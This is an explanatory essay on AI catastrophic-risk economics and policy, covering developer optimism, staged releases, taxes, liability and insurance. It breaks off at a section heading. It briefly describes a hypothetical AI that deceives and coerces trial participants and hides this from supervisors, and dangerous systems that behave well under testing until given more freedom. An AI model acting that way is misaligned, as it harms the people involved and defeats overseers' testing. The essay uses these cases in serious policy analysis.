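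These problems call for different remedies. Sharing evidence among companies would reduce the curse but would do little about selection if all of them started out optimistic. Correcting for selection would require people from outside the industry to take part in the decision. Having the risk judged by someone whose income doesn't depend on the answer would help against motivated reasoning.

### What surveys and company leaders say about the risk

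If selection for optimism were strong, people who run AI companies should give lower estimates of the risk than other informed people do. The available estimates allow only a rough comparison because they refer to different events and periods.

| Who and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16% |
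| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 10% if AI progress to 2030 is rapid, 2% if slow |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

The first row comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this question, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The survey is still a standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models and compared their answers with the researchers'. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, on another of the survey's questions about extreme outcomes,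 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" result, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. More than half gave at least 10% in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites.

The second row is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) at 70%, and the general public at 35%. So knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about it, though the experts on the panel don't decide on releases.

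Neither Anthropic figure is low by these standards. Amodei's estimate, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites, is higher than the median researcher's in 2023, although it covers a wider range of disasters. Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the company, gave a higher probability than most researchers did, and for a worse event within a shorter time, in a post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10–30% for Elon Musk, who founded xAI. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is the clearest case of a leading figure in the industry who considers the risk tiny.

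The simplest version of the selection story, that AI companies are run by people who see no danger, is therefore wrong for several of the most important companies. Selection may instead mainly remove the most worried people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who puts the risk above 95%, doesn't run an AI company, and it would be odd if anyone with that view did. In the 2023 survey, the mean was three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If a company hired only from the less worried half, everyone on its staff would put the risk at 5% or less, while the mean for the profession was 16%.

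Self-selection can produce differences of that size. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject. They were asked almost the same question as the researchers, more than two years later. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The slightly different wording and AI progress between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

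Worried people can also leave. In May 2024 OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, after both its leaders resigned. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of racing towards an AI that could kill everyone. Each departure leaves the remaining staff a little less worried on average. But many worried employees stay. Researchers at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon's warning (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*), and the company's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced models.

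These figures rest on little data, as Shendruk complains of all such estimates. People may also adjust them to suit an audience. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing more fear in private. If so, the public estimates understate how worried the leaders are, and the selection of optimists is weaker than it looks.

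A better test would be to ask the same question of people who took jobs at AI companies and similar people who turned down such jobs, then ask both groups again a few years later. A gap between the groups' first answers would point to selection. If the gap appeared only later, motivated reasoning would be more likely, although the staff might instead have learned something reassuring.

The public record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, its co-founder Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Ten years later, in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, he still thought the risks were real but said the only proper way to deal with them was to "ship product and learn". Running a company that sells AI may have made this view attractive to him. But by then, OpenAI had also released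 several generations of models without a catastrophe, which is a reason for anyone to change their mind.

Optimism may not be needed to explain why these companies go ahead. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is below the 30% risk that the company's owners in the earlier illustration would accept. It is also below the 29% limit for Jones's planner if AI halves the death rate, though well above the 4.9% limit if AI only speeds up growth. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the race, calls it strange to proceed at Amodei's numbers and says that people should be scrambling for an alternative.

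### Founders who trust themselves more than their rivals

People who fear AI have also founded AI companies because they expect someone else to build it anyway. Musk had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but in June 2025 he said that it was happening with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant" (If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*).

Some founders think the world will be safer if their company develops advanced AI first. They can be realistic or even pessimistic about AI in general and still be too optimistic about their own company. Misplaced confidence in their own safety work could produce the optimism about harm that Guerreiro and colleagues assume.

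*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds this belief to its model of two rivals. When both are equally safe, the loss from a catastrophe, D, cancels out of the decision to deploy first. If a firm thinks its own system has a higher probability of being safe than its rival's, the loss no longer cancels. The firm gains an extra incentive to go first of

D × (π_self − π_rival)

where π_self and π_rival are the two probabilities of safety as the firm sees them. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

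In the earlier example, D was 100, deployment cost 1, and a firm that feared its rival needed a prize of at least 1.1 to deploy. If the firm now puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 15%, the premium is 100 × 0.05, or 5, five times the cost of deployment. The firm would deploy first even with no prize. A perceived safety advantage of one percentage point would cover the cost, and if D were 1,000, a tenth of a point would be enough.

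Greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes this firm hurry more. The rival may reason the same way, but at most one of them can be right about being safer. If both systems really carry a 10% risk and there is no prize, the firm loses 1 by going first and makes nobody safer. The planner in that example would have waited until the prize reached 23.3.

The safer firm may be right to deploy first. If its rival is certain to deploy a system with a 15% risk, deploying one with a 10% risk in its place lowers the total risk, and a planner who couldn't stop the race would approve. But if the probability that the rival would deploy is less than two-thirds, holding back leaves a total risk below 10%, and the safer firm increases the risk by going first.

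The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar decision in 1939. He realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on it too, and he helped to start Britain's atomic bomb project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

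Tan presents the saviour premium as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but in the original model an act has the same value whoever carries it out, whereas here the value depends on who acts. The two share a mechanism, because the developer that most overrates its own safety has the strongest reason to go first. If five equally safe developers each misjudge their advantage over the others by a typical error of two percentage points, the most confident will, on average, believe it is 2.3 points safer than its rivals. With D at 100, that is more than enough to make it deploy without a prize.

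As evidence that developers think this way, Tan cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk's presentation of xAI as a corrective to its competitors. Tan also cites Altman's case for AGI led by the United States, but that case is mainly about who would control the technology, and it fits the formula only if the catastrophe includes control by an authoritarian government.

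### How well frontier AI fits the curse

Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, which limits the curse. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer carries out the harmful act in the first example is 40% with three developers, compared with 82% with ten. The chance is even lower if the developers make similar errors, as they may because their training methods are similar. These companies also want profits, so one may release a system that harms the public without having misjudged the harm.

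Making release decisions repeatedly can reduce or increase the danger. A company that sees how people use and misuse one model can judge the next one better. If this experience halves the typical error, the chance that one of five developers carries out the harmful act falls from 58% to 11%. But a company that decides against a release can reconsider it every few months. If the errors in each review are independent, five reviews by one company are as dangerous as one review by each of five companies. In practice, the same people would repeat many of their earlier judgements, which reduces the danger.

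Experience also helps less with the worst risks. A hundred releases without a disaster provide a lot of evidence about ordinary misuse but little about whether a much more capable system would escape human control. Armstrong notes that people who assess rare disasters have to rely on theories because they have so little data, and that their conclusions therefore differ more. Disagreement, and with it the curse, may be greatest for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

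The theory most closely fits the decision to hold back a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model, to learn about its risks before a wider release. Such restraint protects the public only until another developer has a similar model and judges it differently. A government could make the decision for all developers, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey the median expert saw only an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some of the forecasters who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

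The curse is stronger for publishing a model's weights or a dangerous discovery than for selling access to a model. A company can shut down a service that turns out to be harmful, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. More people are also able to publish, and their number grows as knowledge spreads. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and printed it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than the knowledge would.

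## Learning about harm before full release

If a company can undo a release, it can also learn from it by giving the system to a few people and seeing what happens before deciding about everyone else. A planner in that position can choose how many people should use the system while the estimate of its risk improves, rather than having to accept or reject today's estimate.

### Adopting slowly when mistakes may be permanent

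In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to AI, whose output grows faster. If AI turns out to be harmful, each sector using it suffers yearly damage of one to five times its output until it switches back, which some sectors can't do. In one of their examples, schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

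Nobody knows at the start whether AI is harmful, but each year without bad news lowers the estimated chance that it is. In the numerical example, this chance starts at 20%. That is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. If AI is harmful, it takes 20 years on average to find out. After 20 years without bad news, the chance of harm falls to 8%, and after 40 years it falls to 3%.

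The planner switches a sector to AI when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × lifetime loss

where μ is the current chance that AI is harmful, λ is the yearly chance that the harm emerges if it exists (5%), and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back (50%). Take a sector where harmful AI would do damage worth three times its output. At the start, the right-hand side equals 96% of a year's output, and AI is no better than the old technology. By year 35, the right-hand side has fallen to 19%, AI produces that much more than the old technology, and the planner switches.

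A private firm makes the same comparison but counts only the damage it would suffer. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, this is the square root of the total. The firm in this sector therefore counts damage of 1.7 times its output instead of 3 times, and switches in year 27. As an illustration, the table applies their formulas to all sectors for AI that grows 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the old technology.

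| Years without a disaster | Planner, 0.6 points faster | Firms, 0.6 points faster | Planner, 1.8 points faster | Firms, 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% of sectors | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

The planner takes longer to finish adopting the better technology. Damage grows with AI's power, so a sector that can't switch back loses more each year if AI improves quickly. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows at 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Waiting also gives up relatively little, because most of the benefit of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future.

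The planner delays adoption only because some sectors might be unable to switch back to the old technology. If every sector could switch back, the planner would use AI wherever it produced more. The length of the delay also depends on the assumption that AI starts out no better than the old technology. In an illustrative calculation for the slower-growing AI, if AI started out 50% better, the planner would adopt it in 12% of sectors at once and in all of them after about 29 years instead of 43.

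The firms in this model keep everything they produce, so their benefit share is 1 and they may adopt AI too fast but never too slowly. A tax on using AI can correct this if it equals the expected damage the firm ignores. For the sector in the example, the tax would start at 45% of output and fall to 9% by year 35, when the planner would switch to AI.

A single tax rate for all sectors works only if the sectors that endanger others most also endanger themselves most. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt AI at any uniform rate. For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage can use AI freely and the others have to wait until a set date. Both policies require the government to know roughly how much damage AI could do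 in each sector.

### When use is the only way to learn

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harm by waiting, whether or not anyone uses AI. Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms appear only in use. Researchers can test a drug or a building material in a laboratory, but they can't learn there how millions of students will respond to an AI that writes essays.

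Gans's model has two periods. Suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if harmful, also does damage of 4, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, the planner uses AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and that the planner could then withdraw the AI. At a 30% chance of harm, the expected loss in the first period is 0.2. But the 70% chance of finding that the AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second period is worth 0.63 today, so the planner should adopt at once. With learning, the highest acceptable chance of harm rises to 39%. (The January 2024 version of the paper has a sign error in the formula for this limit, which would give 61%.) If the second period counted ten times as much as the first, the limit would be 79%.

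The next table illustrates the best level of use in the first period under different assumptions. In the last two rows, the laboratory detects harm half the time.

| How the planner learns | 10% chance of harm | 20% | 28% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Through use, reversible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Through use, irreversible | 100% | 69% | 42% | 0% |
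| In a laboratory, reversible | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In a laboratory, irreversible | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The case for delay is strongest when laboratory tests can reveal the harm and adoption is permanent, while the case for speed is strongest when harm appears only in use and adoption can be reversed. If harm appears only in use but adoption is permanent, an optimistic planner holds back a little, and a moderately pessimistic one uses AI in part of the economy to learn about the harm.

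Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can survive and respond to. The argument for speed doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to act on what was learned.

Even for survivable harms, the release that the model recommends may be wider than necessary. The model assumes that the chance of discovering harm is proportional to the number of users, so a trial on 5% of people is only 5% as likely to reveal harm as a full release. In practice, the first million users may reveal most of what the next hundred million would. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) is closer to that view than the model is, since it recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than a pause in development.

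### Testing on a limited group

Guerreiro and colleagues model testing with diminishing returns. A developer has finished a system and can release it to everyone or test it on a limited group, which they call beta testing. In a second period, after seeing the results, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it. Users pay the developer everything the system is worth to them, while the harm to other people grows with the number of users. The developer may bear a little of that harm and is usually more optimistic about it than society is.

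This made-up example uses their equations. Each user gains 1 per period and pays it all to the developer. The regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is harmful, in which case each user causes harm of 20 to other people. The developer bears none of this harm. A trial on 10% of the population would certainly reveal whether the system is harmful, and a trial on 2.5% would reveal it half the time. The two periods count equally.

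Full release would bring a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 6 per user, so a planner would test the system first. Each person in the trial brings society an expected net loss of 5, which the planner weighs against the value of learning about the harm. The best trial covers 4.9% of the population and has a 70% chance of giving an answer. Without regulation, the developer would release to everyone at once, because it earns 1 per user and loses nothing.

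If the developer bore some of the harm, it might test, but on too many people. It would get the full value of the information while others bore most of the harm from the trial. A developer that tests voluntarily may therefore still take more risk than a planner would.

The gap widens if users don't notice that a system harms them, for instance by weakening their memory or exploiting a lack of self-control. They will then pay more for it than it is worth, which gives the developer a further reason to release it.

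### Why a tax on each user fails

Taxes usually correct an externality by making the decision-maker pay for it. Suppose the regulator charges the developer for any harm after it happens. A developer that agrees with the regulator about the 30% risk expects to pay 6 per user and runs the trial that the planner would choose, but one that puts the risk at 2% expects to pay only 0.4 per user and releases to everyone.

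The regulator could instead collect a tax on each user in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This works for the second decision. If the trial shows that the system is safe, the tax is zero. If the trial shows that it is harmful, the tax takes all the revenue, so the developer withdraws the system.

But an advance tax doesn't produce a trial of the right size, because developers also disagree about what the trial will find. A developer that is sure its system is safe expects to profit from proving it, so it wants a larger trial than a worried developer facing the same tax. The table gives the size of the trial in the example.

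| Tax per trial user | Developer who puts the risk at 30% | Developer who is sure the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.9% of the population | 10% |
| 8.1 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The regulator would have to charge the confident developer 8.1 and the worried one 6. It can't see what either believes, and if it asks, both will claim to be worried to pay less. The best single rate makes some trials too large and others too small.

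### Release or test, then approve or withdraw

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule solves this problem. The regulator first uses its own estimate of the risk to decide whether to allow a full release or only a trial of limited size. After the trial, the regulator either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

In the example, the regulator would allow a trial on 4.9% of the population. The worried developer and the confident one both want at least that many users, so both run a trial of exactly that size. After the trial, the regulator again relies on its own estimate. It never needs to know what the developer believes, because the limit has the same effect on every developer.

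The rule also works under limited liability, because a limit on users doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay. In the paper's appendix, a developer can't pay more than its sales revenue, and charges for harm then fail even when everyone agrees about the risk. A tax can achieve the same result as the rule if it confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the right number of users, so only a constant charge per user fails.

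A limit, like any veto, can't make an overcautious developer go further. The model has no overcautious developers, because every developer in it keeps the whole benefit and is never more worried than society.

How well the rule works also depends on how accurate the regulator's beliefs are, because Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's estimate of the risk. If the true risk in the example were 2%, immediate release would be best, but the regulator would hold the system back for one period and then block it in the 30% of cases where the trial was inconclusive. The possibility that the regulator overestimates the risk matters because the survey evidence that developers underestimate it is mixed.

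An earlier version of the paper, from December 2023, reached a different conclusion because it let the developer choose how novel a system to build. More novel systems have more uncertain effects. Approval after testing stopped the worst releases, but developers still built systems that were too risky, since they gained from the successes and other people bore much of the harm from systems that passed. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore combined mandatory testing with liability. Even liability capped at the developer's revenue was enough to make it withdraw a system that testing had shown to be harmful, and to discourage it from building such systems.

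That policy's weakness was that it required unnecessary testing. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Sergio Rebelo, one of the economists, compared this to repeating a clinical trial "because you changed the color of an aspirin pill" and suggested exempting systems close to existing ones. The 2026 version addresses the problem by allowing immediate release when the risk is low. But it starts with a finished system, so it doesn't show that approval alone would give developers the right incentives about what to build.

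### Dangers that a trial would miss or cause

If a release can't be undone, the two-stage rule reduces to a single decision. The regulator approves the system if the risk is below the social cutoff and otherwise bans it. A trial adds nothing unless it is safer than a full release.

In the model, a limited release is safer because a trial on 5% of people does 5% of the harm. This assumption is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but wrong for a system that could escape human control or help one user make a deadly virus, since a small group of users might be enough to cause the whole catastrophe.

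Jones's numbers allow a rough estimate of how safe such a trial would need to be. With γ = 2 and no medical benefit, his planner has a utility of 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, meaning that its release would kill everyone, and that a trial would reveal this for certain unless the trial itself caused the catastrophe. The trial is then worth running only if fewer than about one in five dangerous systems would cause the catastrophe during the trial.

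A safe trial may miss the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this, since some uncertainty remains after testing in their model, and a regulator may withdraw a system that has done no visible harm if enough uncertainty is left. How much a clean result should reassure the regulator depends on how often the test catches dangerous systems. For Jones's planner, who accepts a risk of at most 4.9%, an illustrative calculation gives these requirements for a test that never flags a safe system:

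| Risk before the test | Share of dangerous systems the test must catch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% |

A bad test is more dangerous when the regulator trusts it, because a regulator who knows the test is useless will ignore a pass and keep blocking the system. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator thinks the test catches 90% of dangerous systems. In fact it catches only 10%, perhaps because such systems behave well until they have more freedom. After a pass, the regulator would put the risk at 2.4% and approve the system, while the true risk would be 18%.

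Waiting can mislead in the same way. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 30 years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of harm from 20% to 5%, because harm would usually have appeared by then. If harm took 200 years on average to appear, the same 30 years would lower the estimate only to 18%.

### Limited release and outside audits in 2026

In other fields, governments already use trials followed by approval. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, more than 50 financial regulators have let firms test products on a limited number of customers since Britain began doing so in 2015, and American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving cars. The European Union's AI Act also provides for supervised testing before full deployment. The United States has relied more on courts and existing law to deal with harm after it happens.

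Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that an AI company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as an example. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

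The stated purpose was somewhat different. Anthropic's announcement of the release, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes an urgent attempt to let defenders find and fix flaws before other people have similar models. That reduces the harm a later release would do, rather than measuring it as a beta test does. The choice of users also limited what Anthropic could learn about misuse, because large companies securing their own software behave differently from the criminals who might use a public version.

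The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, it said that making these abilities generally available would require safeguards that it had not yet built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had built either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block hacking and sensitive biology requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The Decoder reported that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share a base model. The two announcements are compatible, because the public version blocks the abilities that worried Anthropic most. But outsiders had little chance to judge whether the new safeguards were good enough.

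Anthropic kept this division in its next release. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). The arrangement resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox more than a beta test, since ordinary uses are open to everyone and the most dangerous ones are restricted. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption may be best if safeguards or rules can prevent misuse.

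The main difference is that under the two-stage rule, a regulator who counts everyone's losses sets the size of the trial and decides what happens next. Anthropic discussed its model with American officials but made both decisions itself. Anthropic's restraint could also protect the public only briefly, because the company expected many others to have comparable models within six to twelve months and said they could release them without safeguards.

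The outside audits that six companies agreed to under the White House accord could give a regulator better information than a company's own account of its tests. But the accord is voluntary, and even an accurate audit wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model if the risk the auditors find is below the company's private cutoff.

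## Taxes and liability as ways to close the difference

Taxes and liability rules can lower a company's private cutoff, because they make the company pay for what other people stand to lose.

### The textbook charge

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that taxes could correct markets in which some of the costs fall on outsiders. A Pigouvian tax on releasing an AI system has to count what outsiders gain as well as what they lose. With the same symbols as before (B and H for society's gain and loss, a and b for the company's shares of them), the right charge is

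p(1 − b)H − (1 − p)(1 − a)B

This amount is the expected harm to other people minus the expected benefit to them. Subtracting it from the company's expected payoff gives the planner's payoff, (1 − p)B − pH, so the company releases exactly when the planner would.

Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of killing 340 million people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $3.4 trillion, nearly twice the value of the $1.75 trillion company in the earlier illustration. Few companies could pay a charge that large, and a company would want to only if it expected to earn more than that from the release, so charging for the harm alone would in practice amount to a ban.

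That ban could be a mistake. In the earlier illustration, a successful release was worth $34 trillion, of which the company received $750 billion. At a 0.1% risk, other people would expect to gain about $33 trillion, ten times the expected harm. Under the formula, the charge would then be negative, and the company would receive about $30 trillion. At a 2% risk, the company would pay about $35 trillion.

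As with liability in the model by Choi and colleagues, charging the company for only 2.2% of the expected harm, the same percentage as its share of the benefit, would lead to the same release decisions. At a 0.1% risk, the charge would be about $75 billion. But this smaller charge gives the company too little reason to take care. A precaution that cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% would be worth $3.4 trillion to society but would save the company only $75 billion.

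A tax in advance is easier to pay than damages afterwards, because it charges for a small chance of harm instead of the harm itself. But the government has to estimate that chance. The expected harm would be $340 billion if it put the risk at 0.01%, and $340 trillion if it put the risk at 10%. Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by more than this factor of 1,000. Faivre and Cen call the probability and size of catastrophic harm inherently speculative, and warn that a corrective tax works badly when nobody can estimate the cost it is meant to cover.

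### What to tax

Governments often tax something they can measure instead of the harm itself. Faivre and Cen say that the tax base, the thing a tax applies to, should be verifiable, close to the harm, and within the taxpayer's power to reduce. They discuss several bases, mainly for harms such as job losses and the strain that data centres put on water and electricity supplies. The table describes how similar bases would work for catastrophic risk.

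| Tax base | What it would discourage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each release, at a rate based on its risk | Dangerous releases | Requires a risk estimate for every system and misses models used only inside the company |
| Computing power | Large training runs and heavy use | Taxes safety research too, and charges little for a dangerous system that runs efficiently |
| Paid use of a model | Use by customers | Misses training and internal use |
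| Profits | Little, if it covers all profits | Treats profits from safe and dangerous systems alike |

A tax on all profits barely affects the release decision, because it takes the same fraction of what the owners could gain and what they could lose. A tax on only the extra profits from a release lowers the private cutoff. In an illustrative calculation for the $1.75 trillion company, a 50% tax on those profits lowers the cutoff from 30% to 18%. Lowering it to the planner's 1% would take a tax of about 98%.

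The choice of tax base also affects how companies avoid the tax. If a government taxed only purchases of computing power, large developers could build their own data centres, so Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use as well. Developers could also move their computing to another country. A tax on customers' use suits harms that grow with use. Faivre and Cen favour taxing the developer's own activity when the harm follows from making a model available at all and can't be reversed.

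Critics of such taxes object that companies may treat them as a fee and carry on. This is a problem if the tax is less than the expected harm to others. If the tax covers that harm in full, a release that is still profitable is worth its risk, so going ahead is the intended result. Another problem with a charge per user is that developers can hide what they believe about their systems.

### Leaving the estimate to the company

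Under a liability rule, the company estimates the risk before release, knowing that it will pay if something goes wrong, so the government doesn't have to. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) compares this with climate policy. The damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate, but it is very hard to trace a particular flood to a particular factory, so a tax works better than lawsuits. With AI, the risk that one decision by a laboratory adds is hard to estimate, but it will often be possible to trace an accident to a particular system and its developer.

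The judgment-proof problem limits what liability can do. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate.

Liability has problems with smaller disasters too. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that judges sometimes limit damages they consider enormous, and that victims may never learn that an AI system was involved. A company that underrates its own risk also expects to pay little in damages, so liability deters the most optimistic developers least. For these reasons, van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should supplement regulation, while Weil wants it to be the main tool.

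They also disagree about strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, says that current American negligence law doesn't count holding back a system as a reasonable precaution. Weil argues that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new safety methods instead of only following established ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that it would discourage systems whose benefits to other people exceed their risks.

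Weil proposes making developers pay for the risks and subsidising the benefits separately. In the illustration with a 0.1% risk, releasing the system would benefit society, but the company would gain $750 billion and have to cover $3.4 trillion of expected harm. It would therefore need a subsidy of at least $2.6 trillion to release the system. The research subsidies that Weil cites as a precedent are in the billions of dollars.

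### Damages for near misses

No court could collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so Weil proposes collecting them earlier, from companies whose systems cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Companies would pay them as punitive damages, which courts can already add to a victim's compensation in some cases.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would have cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the 100 participants, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

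A jury has to estimate the 0.2%, and its estimate is as speculative as the one behind a tax. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that the jury has better evidence because it has seen how the system failed.

The award also has to account for risky decisions that never lead to a lawsuit. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's follow-up post, says that developers should expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause. Suppose only one in ten equally dangerous deployments produced an accident that reached court. With an award of $2 billion, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. To make the expected payment equal that cost, the award would have to be $20 billion, or 2,000 times the victims' compensation.

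Larger awards eventually exceed what a company can pay. In the illustration with 340 million deaths, even if every dangerous release led to a near miss and a lawsuit, the $1.75 trillion company could pay the full expected cost only for risks up to 0.05%. If only one in ten dangerous releases did, the limit would be 0.005%, or about 1 in 20,000. Near-miss damages therefore help most with small risks of catastrophe, or with disasters much smaller than this one.

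The proposal also depends on small accidents being a warning of large ones. It gives no extra reason for caution to a company that expects no near misses, and a company that expects some might prevent them without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore base the award on how much the precautions that prevent the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. Participants in the clinical trial would receive far more if closer supervision would have halved both risks than if it would have protected only them.

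American courts would have to change two rules to award such damages. They normally require malice or recklessness, and they base punitive damages on harm that has happened, not on catastrophes that were avoided. They are also reluctant to award many times a victim's compensation, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times that amount. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation, which would also let companies know the rules before the first accident.

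### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer would have to convince an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover at an affordable price, or hold enough capital to pay for an accident on its own. An insured developer would pay for risk through its premium as soon as it deployed the system, and an insurer that was less optimistic than the developer about the system's safety would charge more.

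Insurance makes a developer bear the costs of harm only if the developer would otherwise have to pay them. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in comments on a California AI working group's draft report, which had suggested that insurance alone would be enough. A company that nobody can successfully sue has little reason to buy insurance, and an insurer has little reason to check the company's safety.

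Insurers also limit what they will pay. Suppose the law required $20 billion of cover, which Trout considers roughly the most that commercial insurers would provide. If the risk of a catastrophe were 0.1%, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $20 million. If the catastrophe would kill 340 million people, the expected harm would be 170,000 times the premium. Insurance could make developers more careful about accidents that cause up to $20 billion in harm, but the premium would be the same whether a larger disaster killed thousands or millions.

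The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 similarly limits the liability of American nuclear operators. They must buy insurance, and the public bears losses above the cap. Weil rejects this model for AI because the cap removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe and regulators can enforce the necessary rules, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe.

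Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. Most business liability policies are assumed to cover activities that involve AI. But according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers appeared ready to exclude some or all uses of AI at the next renewal because they found the risks too varied and obscure to price. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer offered it, only companies rich enough to insure themselves could deploy powerful models, which would shut out small developers.

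### Making rivals share the bill

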